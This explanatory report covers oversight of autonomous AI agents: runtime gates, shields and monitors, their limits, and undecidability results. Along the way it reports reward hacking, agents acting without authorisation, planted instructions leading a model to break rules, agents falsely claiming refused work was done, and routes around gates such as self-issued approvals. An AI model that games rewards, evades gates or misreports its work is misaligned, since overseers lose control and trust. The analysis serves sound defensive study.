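# Monitoring and sanctioning autonomous AI systems: what oversight can and cannot guarantee

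## What does it take to oversee an AI system that acts on its own?

Overseeing an autonomous AI system means keeping it within its limits while it works. People set rules for it, watch what it does, stop it when it goes wrong and hold someone responsible for the damage. These systems are AI agents, which pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions, usually through software tools. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and is responsible for it.

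Agents often work for long stretches with nobody watching. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs an international scientific assessment of AI risks, said that agents can "work on a problem for you for hours, days", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. Bengio thinks more autonomy means less oversight. This problem became pressing in 2026, when OpenAI warned more than 100 organisations of possible unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Indian Express. How much oversight can guarantee depends heavily on which rule the agent is supposed to follow.

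### How an agent works

Suppose a company hands its supplier payments to an agent. The agent reads each invoice that arrives by email, looks up the matching order, decides whether the invoice is valid and instructs the bank. The agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text. Some of that text is commands, which ordinary software carries out, such as a database query, an email or a bank transfer. The software returns the result to the model as text, the model produces the next command, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The full sequence of an agent's observations, reasoning and actions in one task is called its trajectory.

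*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) divides the resources around the model into planning, memory and tool use. Planning breaks a large task into smaller ones. Memory stores information outside the model for the agent to retrieve when needed. Tool use relies on application programming interfaces, which let one program call another. Through such an interface, an agent can submit a user's credentials and complete a financial transaction by itself. This ability to act is the main difference from earlier generative AI. Kolt notes that an agent can carry out an online fraud rather than just explain how to do it, as a chatbot can.

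Developers shape much of an agent's behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a reward function gives each attempt a numerical score, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants, so a model can score highly without doing what the developer wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to spin in circles around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Researchers use the term reward hacking for behaviour that earns a high training score in a way the designers did not intend.

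Many models also write out their reasoning before they act or answer. This text is called the chain of thought, and one early way to get it was to have the agent instruct itself to "think step by step". For the paying agent, it might record that an invoice matches order 114, that the amount is 3,200 euros and that no approval is needed. Overseers may be tempted to use this text as evidence because they can read it, but it isn't guaranteed to include every consideration that led to the payment.

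A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment where an agent can act without touching systems outside it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists this kind of confinement among its priorities for agents, so that mistakes stay contained. The company could first run its agent in a sandbox, with a copy of the accounts and a simulated bank. But it would have to connect the agent to the real bank before the agent could pay suppliers.

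Once the agent has access to the real bank, the company gives it three rules:

- Never pay more than 5,000 euros without approval.
- Eventually pay every valid invoice.
- Never favour a supplier for an improper reason.

The three rules are very different to oversee, though an accountant would probably accept them all without question. An overseer can check the spending limit against the amount in the payment instruction. The duty to pay has no deadline, so an invoice that is unpaid on any given day may be one the agent has not reached yet. The ban on favouritism depends on the agent's reason for paying, and a payment made for a bad reason can be identical to one made for a good reason.

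### Speed and hidden action

Long before autonomous AI systems existed, Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people may well understand what a machine has done only long after it has finished, when criticism no longer helps. He compared them to a driver who reacts to what he sees but stops the car only after it has hit the wall.

Wiener, a mathematician, also saw that an off switch is not enough, because people need to know when to use it. He compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but do not signal their position, so the patient cannot stand. In another of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The same problem arises when the paying agent sends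 a transfer in a second and the accountant does not open the ledger until Friday.

Wiener concluded that when a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. That demands a lot of whoever writes the purpose down. It also assumes that nobody can intervene, which is premature for a system whose every payment has to pass through a bank, since the bank could block the payments.

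Economists met a related difficulty in ordinary employment. In a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent, here usually a person) whose actions the principal cannot fully see. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, wrote the outcome as

x = x(a, θ)

where a is the agent's action and θ stands for chance. The principal sees x but neither a nor θ, so a poor result may reflect idleness or bad luck. If the principal could see a, a contract that penalised the wrong action would be enough. In general, Holmstrom observed, full observation is either impossible or prohibitively costly.

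Holmstrom's example of a machine repairman shows how much effort can be lost when the owner can't observe it. The repairman's effort determines how long the machine will run, on average, before it breaks down. With the numbers Holmstrom chose, the repairman puts in an effort of 1 when the owner can observe it. When the owner can observe only the running time, he puts in one half, even under the best contract available, and the expected running time halves too. The same model shows that any additional information about a worker's effort, even from an imperfect monitor, can make both worker and owner better off.

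What the theory says about information applies to AI agents almost unchanged. The company can see that its ledger balances without knowing how the agent chose whom to pay first. Applying the theory of incentives needs care, however. Holmstrom's repairman dislikes effort and wants money. An AI agent need not care about money, as Kolt points out, and its failures often come from lack of competence where a human agent's would come from lack of motivation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that an AI agent gets its goal from its designers, so a conflict of interest arises only where the stated reward departs from what people value, which they expect to happen routinely.

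### Five steps, and what fails without each

Oversight is a loop of five steps: stating the rule, observing the action, judging it, intervening, and then correcting or sanctioning. A correction often includes a better rule, which starts the loop again. Researchers divide these steps differently, but they differ more in their labels than in the work they describe. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes specification, action and inspection, and relates them to five functions that Thomas Sheridan identified in human supervision of automated systems. For robots and other embodied agents, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) places policy evaluation, monitoring, interruption, rollback, human override and logging in a single software layer between the agent's intention and its execution.

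The other steps depend on a stated rule. "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express. Even a stated rule has gaps. Economists call a contract complete and contingent if it fixes the consequences of every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that nobody manages to write one because people cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, and an enforcer cannot verify some of the facts that matter. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but it does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Similarly, the company's spending limit does not specify whether the 5,000 euro ceiling applies to each payment or each invoice. Two payments of 4,000 euros on one invoice would be within the limit if it applies to payments, but over it if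 it applies to invoices.

If nobody observes an agent's actions, people discover breaches only through their consequences, for example when an unpaid supplier calls. The usual remedy is a monitor, a system that reads the agent's activity and flags apparent misconduct during or after the act. A monitor needs a trustworthy record, and Arora warned that a monitor relying on records the agent can edit has a weak point.

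Overseers must judge what an AI system does as well as record it, or the logs go unused. Companies increasingly give the judging to other AI systems, because there is too much activity for people to review by hand. The choice of measure also matters. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Contract Theory* (2016), describes a result of Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom that when a job has many parts, strong rewards for the parts that are easy to measure draw effort away from the rest. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creativity. Similarly, an operator who scored an AI agent on how many invoices it paid per hour, and then retrained it on that score, could expect it to check the invoices less carefully.

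An alert alone does not stop the payment. To intervene, a person or program with the necessary authority has to be able to block the action, pause the agent, withdraw its access to tools or pass the decision to a person in time. An alert without that ability is the reverse of Wiener's point about the switch, because the information exists but the means of acting on it are missing.

The loop ends with a correction or a sanction. A correction changes the agent or its permissions after misconduct, for example by pausing it, rolling it back to an earlier version or retraining it. A sanction is a penalty for misconduct, imposed on the agent or on those responsible for it. Without either, an operator who stops one bad payment may face the same one next week. Finding the responsible person can be hard. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a situation in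 which the product team owns the model, engineering owns the infrastructure and compliance owns the policy, and no team can reconstruct who authorised a disputed decision. The same paper finds that current standards mostly cover stating rules. One certification standard, AIUC-1, requires companies to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions" but does not specify how.

### Before, during and after the act

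Overseers can apply these steps at different times, and the timing limits what the steps can achieve. Kolt also groups the traditional tools for managing human agents by when they are used, with incentives before delegation, monitoring during the work, and enforcement afterwards.

A check before an action can prevent harm altogether. It is a gate if it is outside the agent and every action must pass it before taking effect. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a policy engine that rules on each proposed step before the agent proceeds, based on that step and the path the agent has followed so far. The engine can also pause the task, save its state and ask a person for approval. With a record of earlier payments, such a check could detect the second 4,000-euro payment on the same invoice. However, it can use only the information available at that moment, and it covers only the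 steps that reach it.

Monitoring an agent while it acts can reveal patterns that no single action shows. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* calls failures that emerge only over many actions "trajectory-level failures". One early payment to a supplier is unremarkable, but fifty in a row while competing suppliers wait should prompt a question. By the time the pattern is clear, the agent has already sent most of those payments. Partnership on AI also warns, in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, that real-time monitoring can add costs comparable to those of deploying the agent, and that a poorly calibrated system may overwhelm users with alerts or miss critical failures.

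Checks after the task can draw on the most evidence, including bank statements and complaints from suppliers. They can support a correction or a sanction, but they come too late to prevent the error. This is a serious limit for an agent that makes payments, because Partnership on AI classes financial transactions as irreversible, alongside deleted data and sent messages. It recommends controls at several points in the workflow, since no single control catches every failure. A company with limited money should probably pay first for a check just before the transfer.

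### Assurance, estimate and guarantee

People who call an agent "safe" may be making any of several claims, and the claims need different support.

A developer's assurance is a statement that a system behaves well or that the company handles it responsibly. After its agents acted without authorisation, OpenAI said that stronger safeguards should include clear thresholds for intervention and the ability to halt a run that crosses them. Outsiders can learn from this what OpenAI considers good practice, but they need evidence they can examine to determine whether a threshold would have halted a particular run.

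An auditor can estimate how often an agent breaks a rule by checking a random sample of its actions. If four of 2,000 payments drawn at random from last year's broke a rule, the estimated breach rate is 0.2 percent, or about 200 breaches among 100,000 payments a year. This estimate has a margin of error and does not identify the breaches outside the sample. It applies to next year only if the agent, the suppliers and the invoices stay much the same.

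A guarantee is a claim that holds in every run as long as its stated assumptions hold. Sampling runs can only give an estimate, and current technology offers little hope of a guarantee about the model itself. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the assessment that Bengio chairs, reports that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely. A guarantee therefore has to come from something simpler that surrounds the model. If the bank accepts instructions only from a gate, and the gate refuses every payment above 5,000 euros that lacks a valid approval, then no such payment goes out unapproved, whatever the model does. This assumes that the gate's software works correctly, that there is no other route to the bank and that the agent cannot forge an approval. If any of these assumptions fails, the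 company loses the guarantee, and it won't know the error rate unless someone has measured it.

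## Which rules can be enforced by checking each action first?

The gate between the paying agent and the bank is what computer security engineers call a reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the idea for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks each request a program makes to use a file or device, and allows or refuses it. Every request must pass through the monitor, no program may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works.

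For the payment gate, the first two conditions mean that the agent has no other route to the bank and cannot forge an approval. The third is a reason to keep the gate simple. Unlike with a language model, an engineer can read a page of code that compares an amount with 5,000 and be fairly sure what it does.

Even a gate that meets all three conditions can enforce only some rules. Computer scientists worked out which ones well before anyone built agents on language models. Their answer still applies because it depends on what the monitor can observe and do, not on which program it monitors.

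### Safety and liveness

The theory sorts rules by when, if ever, a breach can be established. A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens, so any breach shows at a definite point in the trajectory. The spending limit is one, because a payment that exceeds it breaks the rule as soon as it goes out, and nothing the agent does later can undo the breach. A liveness property is a rule that some good thing eventually happens, so no finite record can prove a breach. The duty to pay every valid invoice eventually is one, because an unpaid invoice could still be paid later.

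Leslie Lamport introduced the idea of a safety property in 1977, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider developed the theory in the 1980s. In the formal version, σ is a trajectory, σ[..i] is its first i steps and Γ is the set of trajectories that the rule accepts. Γ is a safety property if, for every σ,

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

In words, every trajectory that breaks the rule has an opening stretch that no continuation can repair.

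*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a monitor that can only watch a program and halt it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that meet three conditions. First, each run must keep or break the rule on its own, without comparison to other possible runs, because the monitor observes only one run. Second, if the opening of a run breaks the rule, every continuation must break it too. The program might stop at any moment, so a monitor that waited for later steps to repair a bad opening could allow a violation. Third, any run that breaks the rule must do so within a finite number of steps, because the monitor can only reject a run after finitely many steps.

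The converse of the theorem is false, because some safety properties have no monitor. A monitor is a program, so it must be able to compute from the record so far that the next step would be a breach. Viswanathan, and later Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, added this condition to the theory. For the spending limit, the computation is simple addition. For some other rules, no program can do the computation, and rules about an agent's intentions raise separate difficulties.

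Schneider's result has two practical consequences. First, several gates in a row enforce all of their rules together, so the company can write one gate for the spending limit and another for a list of banned suppliers, and test them separately. Second, a gate for a stricter rule also enforces any looser rule that the stricter one implies, though it refuses some actions that the looser rule allows. For example, a gate that refuses every payment enforces the spending limit but also blocks payments within it.

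### The payment gate as a state machine

Suppose the company applies its spending limit to each invoice, so the agent needs approval to pay more than 5,000 euros in total on any one invoice. Schneider writes such rules as security automata. An automaton has a set of states, a starting state and a transition function, which gives the next state for each step the program attempts. If the function gives no next state, the monitor stops the step.

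For this rule, the state is s, the total that the agent has already paid on the invoice without approval. It starts at zero. When the agent proposes another unapproved payment of x euros, the gate applies

s → s + x, if s + x ≤ 5,000

no transition, if s + x > 5,000

The agent's first payment of 4,000 euros raises the total from 0 to 4,000, and the gate passes the payment to the bank. A second payment of 4,000 would raise the total to 8,000, but no transition exists for that, so the gate blocks the payment. The total stays at 4,000, and a later payment of 1,000 would still go through. Payments with a valid approval go through without changing the total.

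To do this, the gate has to keep track of what it has already let through. Schneider notes that some rules need memory that grows without limit, and gives a running sum as an example. The payment gate avoids this problem because it never lets s rise above 5,000, so it needs to store only one small number for each open invoice.

Schneider's monitor would shut the agent down at the second payment, whereas most gates for agents block the action, return a reason and let the agent try something else. Schneider found that letting monitors notify the program does not enlarge the set of rules they can enforce.

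The gate cannot make the agent pay an invoice. If the agent sends no instruction, the automaton receives no input and s does not change. Schneider gives a similar example from electronic commerce, in which the only action a seller may take after a customer pays is to provide the service. A monitor can enforce that rule, but a seller who stops working also complies. The stronger rule, that payment guarantees service, is not a safety property.

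A gate that checks each action first can't enforce a deadline, even though a rule such as "Pay every valid invoice within 30 days" is a safety property, meaning that a breach is definite once the thirtieth day ends. The rule is broken by the passing of time, which the gate can't block, and halting the agent would only make the breach certain. Schneider made the same argument about a rule that nobody should wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource, noting that stopping a clock doesn't stop time. Basin et al. (2012) incorporated this limit into the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

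The gate can do more to enforce a deadline if the company counts steps instead of days. The company could require that the agent make no more than 20 other payments before it pays a given invoice. After the twentieth, the gate would refuse every action except paying that invoice. But the agent could still comply by doing nothing. A company that cares about its deadlines needs something besides a gate, such as an alarm on day 25 that alerts a person who can pay.

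### Monitors that change actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied edit automata, which are monitors that can halt a program, suppress an action it attempts, or insert an action on its behalf. They proved that these monitors can enforce all safety properties and some other properties.

Suppose every payment must have a matching ledger entry. A record that ends with an unmatched payment breaks the rule, but a later entry can repair it, so the rule is not a safety property. If the payment comes first, a monitor that can only halt the agent must either stop a legitimate payment or let it through and risk that the entry never follows. An edit automaton holds the payment until the agent writes the entry, then releases both, so no payment goes out without an entry. This works only if the payment can be delayed without harm. It would fail if the agent needed the bank's confirmation before it could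 write the entry.

The monitor could also use insertion to pay the unpaid invoice itself on day 29, but only if it could determine whether the invoice is valid. The company bought the agent to make that judgement, and a monitor that could make it would no longer be small enough to verify. The exception is invoices that match an order to the cent, which a few lines of code could recognise and for which the company may not need an agent.

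Machine-learning researchers developed a similar device for agents that learn by trial and error, which will try dangerous actions unless something prevents them. In 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a shield that either offers the agent only safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, both during training and afterwards. Software computes the shield in advance from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment.

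A shield must block any action that would make a later breach unavoidable, so it has to predict the consequences of each action, which the payment gate does not. For example, a robot driving fast towards a wall has not yet broken a rule against collisions, but it may already be unable to brake in time. The shield is only as reliable as its model of the environment, and a robot's track is much easier to model than a company's inbox. Payments are easier to check because, until the money leaves, the gate can always refuse a payment, and refusing is always enough to keep within the limit.

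### Gates around language models

The same approach is now used for agents built on language models. AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun published in 2025, lets a developer write rules about an agent's tool calls without retraining the model. When a call triggers a rule, software outside the model checks the rule's conditions and can block the call before it takes effect.

Checking each call on its own would miss the second payment of 4,000 euros. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for an agent that arranges medical evacuations in a simulated military operation. They wrote nine sequences of calls that break a rule and nine legitimate ones. A simple gate in the style of AgentSpec, with no memory of earlier calls, missed six of the nine breaches and refused three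 of the nine legitimate sequences. A monitor that combined the call history with locations and document contents caught every breach and refused no legitimate sequence. Its checks took about five microseconds per call, so speed is not an obstacle. The comparison favors the new monitor, however, because its designers wrote both the test cases and the simple gate.

In their larger experiment, Kekatos and colleagues ran the same planner with and without a shield. The planner was a script designed to evacuate casualties quickly, and it did not take into account the rules about who may receive a patient's record. The shield tried each proposed tool call on a copy of the simulated world and allowed it only if the result broke no rule. Without the shield, the planner delivered the record in all 400 episodes but broke a rule in 77 percent of them. With the shield, it broke no rules and delivered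 the record in 85 percent. In the other 60 episodes, no permitted hospital was within reach, so the planner could have delivered the record only by breaking a rule. About four in five of the episodes in which the shield refused a call still ended in a lawful delivery, with a median of two extra tool calls.

A script programmed to handle refusals is an easy test for the shield. Kekatos and colleagues also tried a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 12 episodes in each condition. When they planted instructions to break the rules, the model broke them in six episodes without the shield and in none with it. With so few episodes, the true rate with the shield could still be as high as 24 percent. In episodes without planted instructions, the shield refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode, although the unshielded model had broken a rule in only one episode of 12. So the shield can obstruct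 an agent that mostly follows the rules.

Blocking an action can also help an agent succeed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service problems. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even if company policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini, an older and inexpensive model, 78 percent of failures were silent, meaning the booking database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. Reddy and colleagues put four gates in front of the tools, each a short program that reads the database and applies one rule, such as which reservations qualify for cancellation.

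The gates raised the agent's success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 percent over 250 runs. A repeat with three times as many runs found almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. The gates probably help because a wrongful cancellation ruins the task, while an agent whose cancellation is refused can still succeed. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all five attempts rose even more, from 8 to 26 percent. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, also attempted forbidden changes, and the gates raised its success rate from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, though nobody has repeated that test.

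When Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the correct solution of the task, the cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its refusals, but the baggage gate was right in only two of 42. A faulty gate makes the same mistake every time, but this consistency makes it easy to find for anyone who checks. In a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools already refuse forbidden requests, extra gates brought no benefit.

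Longer jobs need a gate that tracks progress. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave agents a ten-step purchasing project over 44 turns of conversation. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one midway and mentioned finished steps again. An episode counted as a success only if the agent did every required step exactly once and nothing else, apart from one repeat that the user explicitly requested. The conditions used the same rules, model and conversations, and differed only in the agent's access to the record of progress. The table gives the success rates for Qwen3-235B, an open model, over 128 episodes in each condition.

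| What the agent receives | Success without step-by-step reasoning | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist each turn | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% |
| The same instruction, plus a gate that refuses violations | 98% | 95% |

A common failure was repeating a finished step when the user mentioned it again. For the paying agent, that would mean paying an invoice twice because the supplier sent a reminder. Giving the model an accurate checklist often did not prevent this. When the model reasoned before each turn, the differences between neighbouring rows were no longer statistically significant, so much of the gate's advantage came from a weakness that better models may not have.

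The errors that remained with the gate in place were mostly omissions, as one would expect from Schneider's theorem. Zhang and colleagues traced 68 of these errors. In 35, the gate's record was wrong and it blocked a step that was due. In 17, the gate signaled the agent to proceed but the agent declined, and the gate could not make it act. In the other 16, the agent attempted a step with a wrong code or order number.

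Gates work worst when applying the rule requires interpretation. In another benchmark, the agent had to recognise from free text when it was time to do a task. A gate that enforced a language model's interpretation of the text refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct choices. A smaller Qwen model's success rate was 55 percent with this gate and 63 percent with no help.

### Blocking an action and finishing the task

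*The Verifier Tax*, by Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), reports the most pessimistic result. They ran 2,970 episodes of airline and retail tasks with two small open models, and counted a success as safe only if the agent broke no rules along the way. Their verifier blocked up to 94 percent of forbidden actions, but the safe success rate stayed under 5 percent in most settings. After a block, the agents recovered in at most 21 percent of cases, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. Checking also at least doubled the amount of text the models had to process.

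These numbers are weaker evidence about gates than they appear. The verifier was the same language model under a different prompt, so it could misjudge an action just as the agent could. After three attempts at the same turn, the system let the last proposal through even if the verifier rejected it. The 94 percent figure is also ambiguous, because the paper's abstract applies it to forbidden actions, while its introduction applies it to episodes in which the verifier blocked something. Such an episode can also contain forbidden actions that got through.

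Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. One of their main findings is that blocking unsafe steps does not ensure that an agent completes its task safely. They acknowledge that this finding rests only on the experiment by Sah and colleagues. They grade the certainty of seven of the review's nine main claims as "Very Low", the lowest grade, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

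The general claim doesn't depend on the 5 percent figure, though, because a gate only guarantees that certain things won't happen, not that the agent will complete its task. In one of the airline tasks, Reddy and colleagues observed the agent run into the same gate repeatedly and fail all five attempts. How often this happens is an open question. It probably depends on whether a permitted route to the goal exists and whether the agent can find it after a refusal. The scripted planner in the evacuation experiment had explicit instructions for finding another route, while the small models in the retail tasks mostly failed to find one.

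The agent also needs to learn of the refusal in time. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the smaller Qwen model wrote replies that read as if the work were complete after 70 of 86 refused actions. When the model was notified in the same turn, it did so in none of 89 cases. Without such notice, the paying agent might tell a supplier that its money is on the way when the gate has just stopped the transfer. A company that judges its gate by the number of blocked payments would miss such false messages. It should also count the valid invoices that the agent pays within the rules, and send the refused ones to a person.

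### Assumptions behind the guarantee

Designers can easily miss a route around a gate. Kekatos and colleagues searched for and found ways around their own shield, because it did not cover every tool and accepted approvals that the agent could issue itself. They repaired both faults and added a test that tries each tool that can place a record. They concluded that complete enforcement is "a property of the tool surface, not of the clause set". Schneider had already warned that a rule against sending messages after reading a file holds only if the programmer has identified every way to send a message, and that some may be hard to find. For the company, this means looking for every way money can leave, including refunds, cards and standing orders, and looking again whenever the agent gets a new tool.

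The gate must have accurate data as well as being out of the agent's reach. If the company runs two copies of the agent, their payments must count toward the same total, because two separate gates would each allow 4,000 euros on the same invoice. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted their gate's data, success dropped from 98 to 72 percent with an average of less than one error per episode, and to 6 percent with six or seven errors. The payment gate should therefore take its totals from the bank's confirmations and its invoice numbers from the order system, rather than from the agent's reports.

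Someone has to turn the company's rule into code, which is hard to do correctly. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language, and 25 to 34 percent of the translations had the right meaning. People make such mistakes too. A fault in the evacuation shield made it refuse all 33 lawful requests of one kind. The hand-written tests missed the fault, and Kekatos and colleagues found it only when they generated test cases at random.

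A system can check every action and still misjudge some of them. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* includes a proof that its layer for robots checks every action. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2 percent (± 2.7 points) of the unauthorised ones. That is a good detection rate, but it is an estimate and does not guarantee that the layer will stop any given unauthorised action.

Finally, the guarantee depends on what happens when the gate breaks down. Reddy and colleagues built their gates to fail open, so a crashed gate lets the agent's action through. This suited their experiment, because they did not want faulty gates to cause false refusals. A gate in front of a bank account should fail closed, blocking every action until someone repairs it, even though this will delay payments to suppliers.

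## What can no monitor guarantee?

The payment gate checks each payment as it comes, so it does not have to predict what the agent will do. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no tool can read an agent's program before deployment and correctly determine, for every program, whether the agent will ever cause harm. The proof is valid, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. Other limits on oversight do not depend on this proof, and they probably matter more to a company that runs an ordinary agent.

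### From halting to harm

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. Suppose a program called Halt could. A programmer could then write a second program, G, that takes the code of any program and uses Halt to predict whether that program stops when it receives its own code as input. If Halt predicts that the program stops, G runs forever, and if Halt predicts that it runs forever, G stops. When G receives its own code, it does the opposite of what Halt predicts for it, so Halt is wrong in at least one case and cannot exist.

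Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would do the same job as Halt. Suppose Harm(R, D) always finishes and correctly reports whether program R, given input D, will harm people. For any program T and input I, they construct a new program:

HaltHarm(T, I): run T on I, then run HarmHumans

HarmHumans is a routine that certainly harms people. T runs in isolation and cannot harm anyone, so HaltHarm causes harm only if it reaches its second step, which happens only if T stops. Therefore

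Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true ⇔ T stops on I

A harm checker could be used to solve the halting problem, that is, to decide for every program T and input I whether T halts on I. No algorithm can do this, so a harm checker cannot exist.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that no such number exists. The program is therefore safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle ran it for a million steps without incident, but this does not settle whether it would perform the forbidden action later.

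Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from harm to other properties of behaviour. No program can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Never attempts to pay more than 5,000 euros" is as undecidable in this sense as "never harms people". *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) notes that the theorem concerns only behaviour. Properties of the program's text, such as its length, are easy to check.

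The spending limit is still enforceable, because the gate can block an excessive payment without having predicted it.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof is about all programs, but a company usually wants to know about one. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, makes a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet mathematicians have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers likewise verify particular programs, and they can write programs to be easier to verify.

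In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used "busy beavers" to illustrate how hard even small programs can be to analyze. A busy beaver is, roughly, the machine of a given size that does the most work before it stops. They wrote that researchers knew the busy beavers only for machines with fewer than five states, and that about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. Xu (2024), in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, then proved that one of the hardest of these machines never stops. The bbchallenge Collaboration, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, settled the whole five-state case. So researchers found an answer for these machines without a general method. But it came more than three decades after the record-holding machine was discovered in 1989, and a five-state machine is far smaller than any AI system.

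Alfonseca and colleagues apply their theorem to a single AI by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that surpasses people at everything they routinely do but does not run arbitrary programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (de Melo, 2024) similarly argues for architectures that are certain to halt. The assumption that an AI can run any program is realistic for a coding agent, which writes and runs programs, but much less so for the paying agent, which needs only a few fixed tools.

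The theorem also allows a checker that rejects some safe programs but never approves an unsafe one. Pérez-Acle points to the verifier for eBPF, a way of adding small programs to the core of an operating system, which admits only programs it can prove safe. Every such checker fails to approve some safe program of about its own length. That program searches for the checker's approval of itself and misbehaves only if it finds it, so a reliable checker never approves it and it never misbehaves. Pérez-Acle also tested very small model machines with a checker that approved only those with no forbidden operation anywhere. It approved 72 percent of the safe machines with three states but only 47 percent of those with five.

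Finally, the theorem does not apply to checks over a limited number of steps. To check whether a program misbehaves in its first thousand steps, an overseer can run it for a thousand steps in a sandbox. Pérez-Acle proves that no infallible checker can be much faster than this on every program, because a program can run the checker on itself and do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30 percent of the unsafe ones. A 128-step test missed none, whatever the program's length. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that these figures are weak evidence about agents. An agent that has learned from repeated encounters with a check could be much more likely than a random program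 to misbehave where the check does not reach.

Gumbau Mezquita extends the impossibility result to systems that modify themselves. No algorithm can determine, for every such system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next change. Rice's theorem applies again, here to the property of staying safe through a change. As before, a developer may still be able to verify a particular update, but the result gives operators a reason to test an agent again after each one. A gate outside the agent needs no new proof as long as the update leaves the gate and the routes to the bank unchanged.

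### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that aim to prove much more than a spending limit. They have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks each output before it takes effect.

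The payment gate is a small example of this approach. Its world model is the assumption that money leaves only through the gate, its specification is the limit, and its verifier is the comparison with 5,000. Dalrymple and colleagues also list more ambitious cases they consider feasible, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

The verifier may be the easiest of the three components to improve. Finding a proof is laborious, but AI systems could do much of this, and a few hundred lines of code can check the result. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves explain why the other two are harder. A proof about harm requires a definition of harm, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute may track harm well until a capable system starts optimising for it. The world model may also have to predict people, and a model that did this accurately would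 itself be a general AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. It could, for example, list everything a person might do, without predicting which, and the verifier would then have to establish safety for every possibility. They also give a simple calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

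(1 − ε)ⁿ

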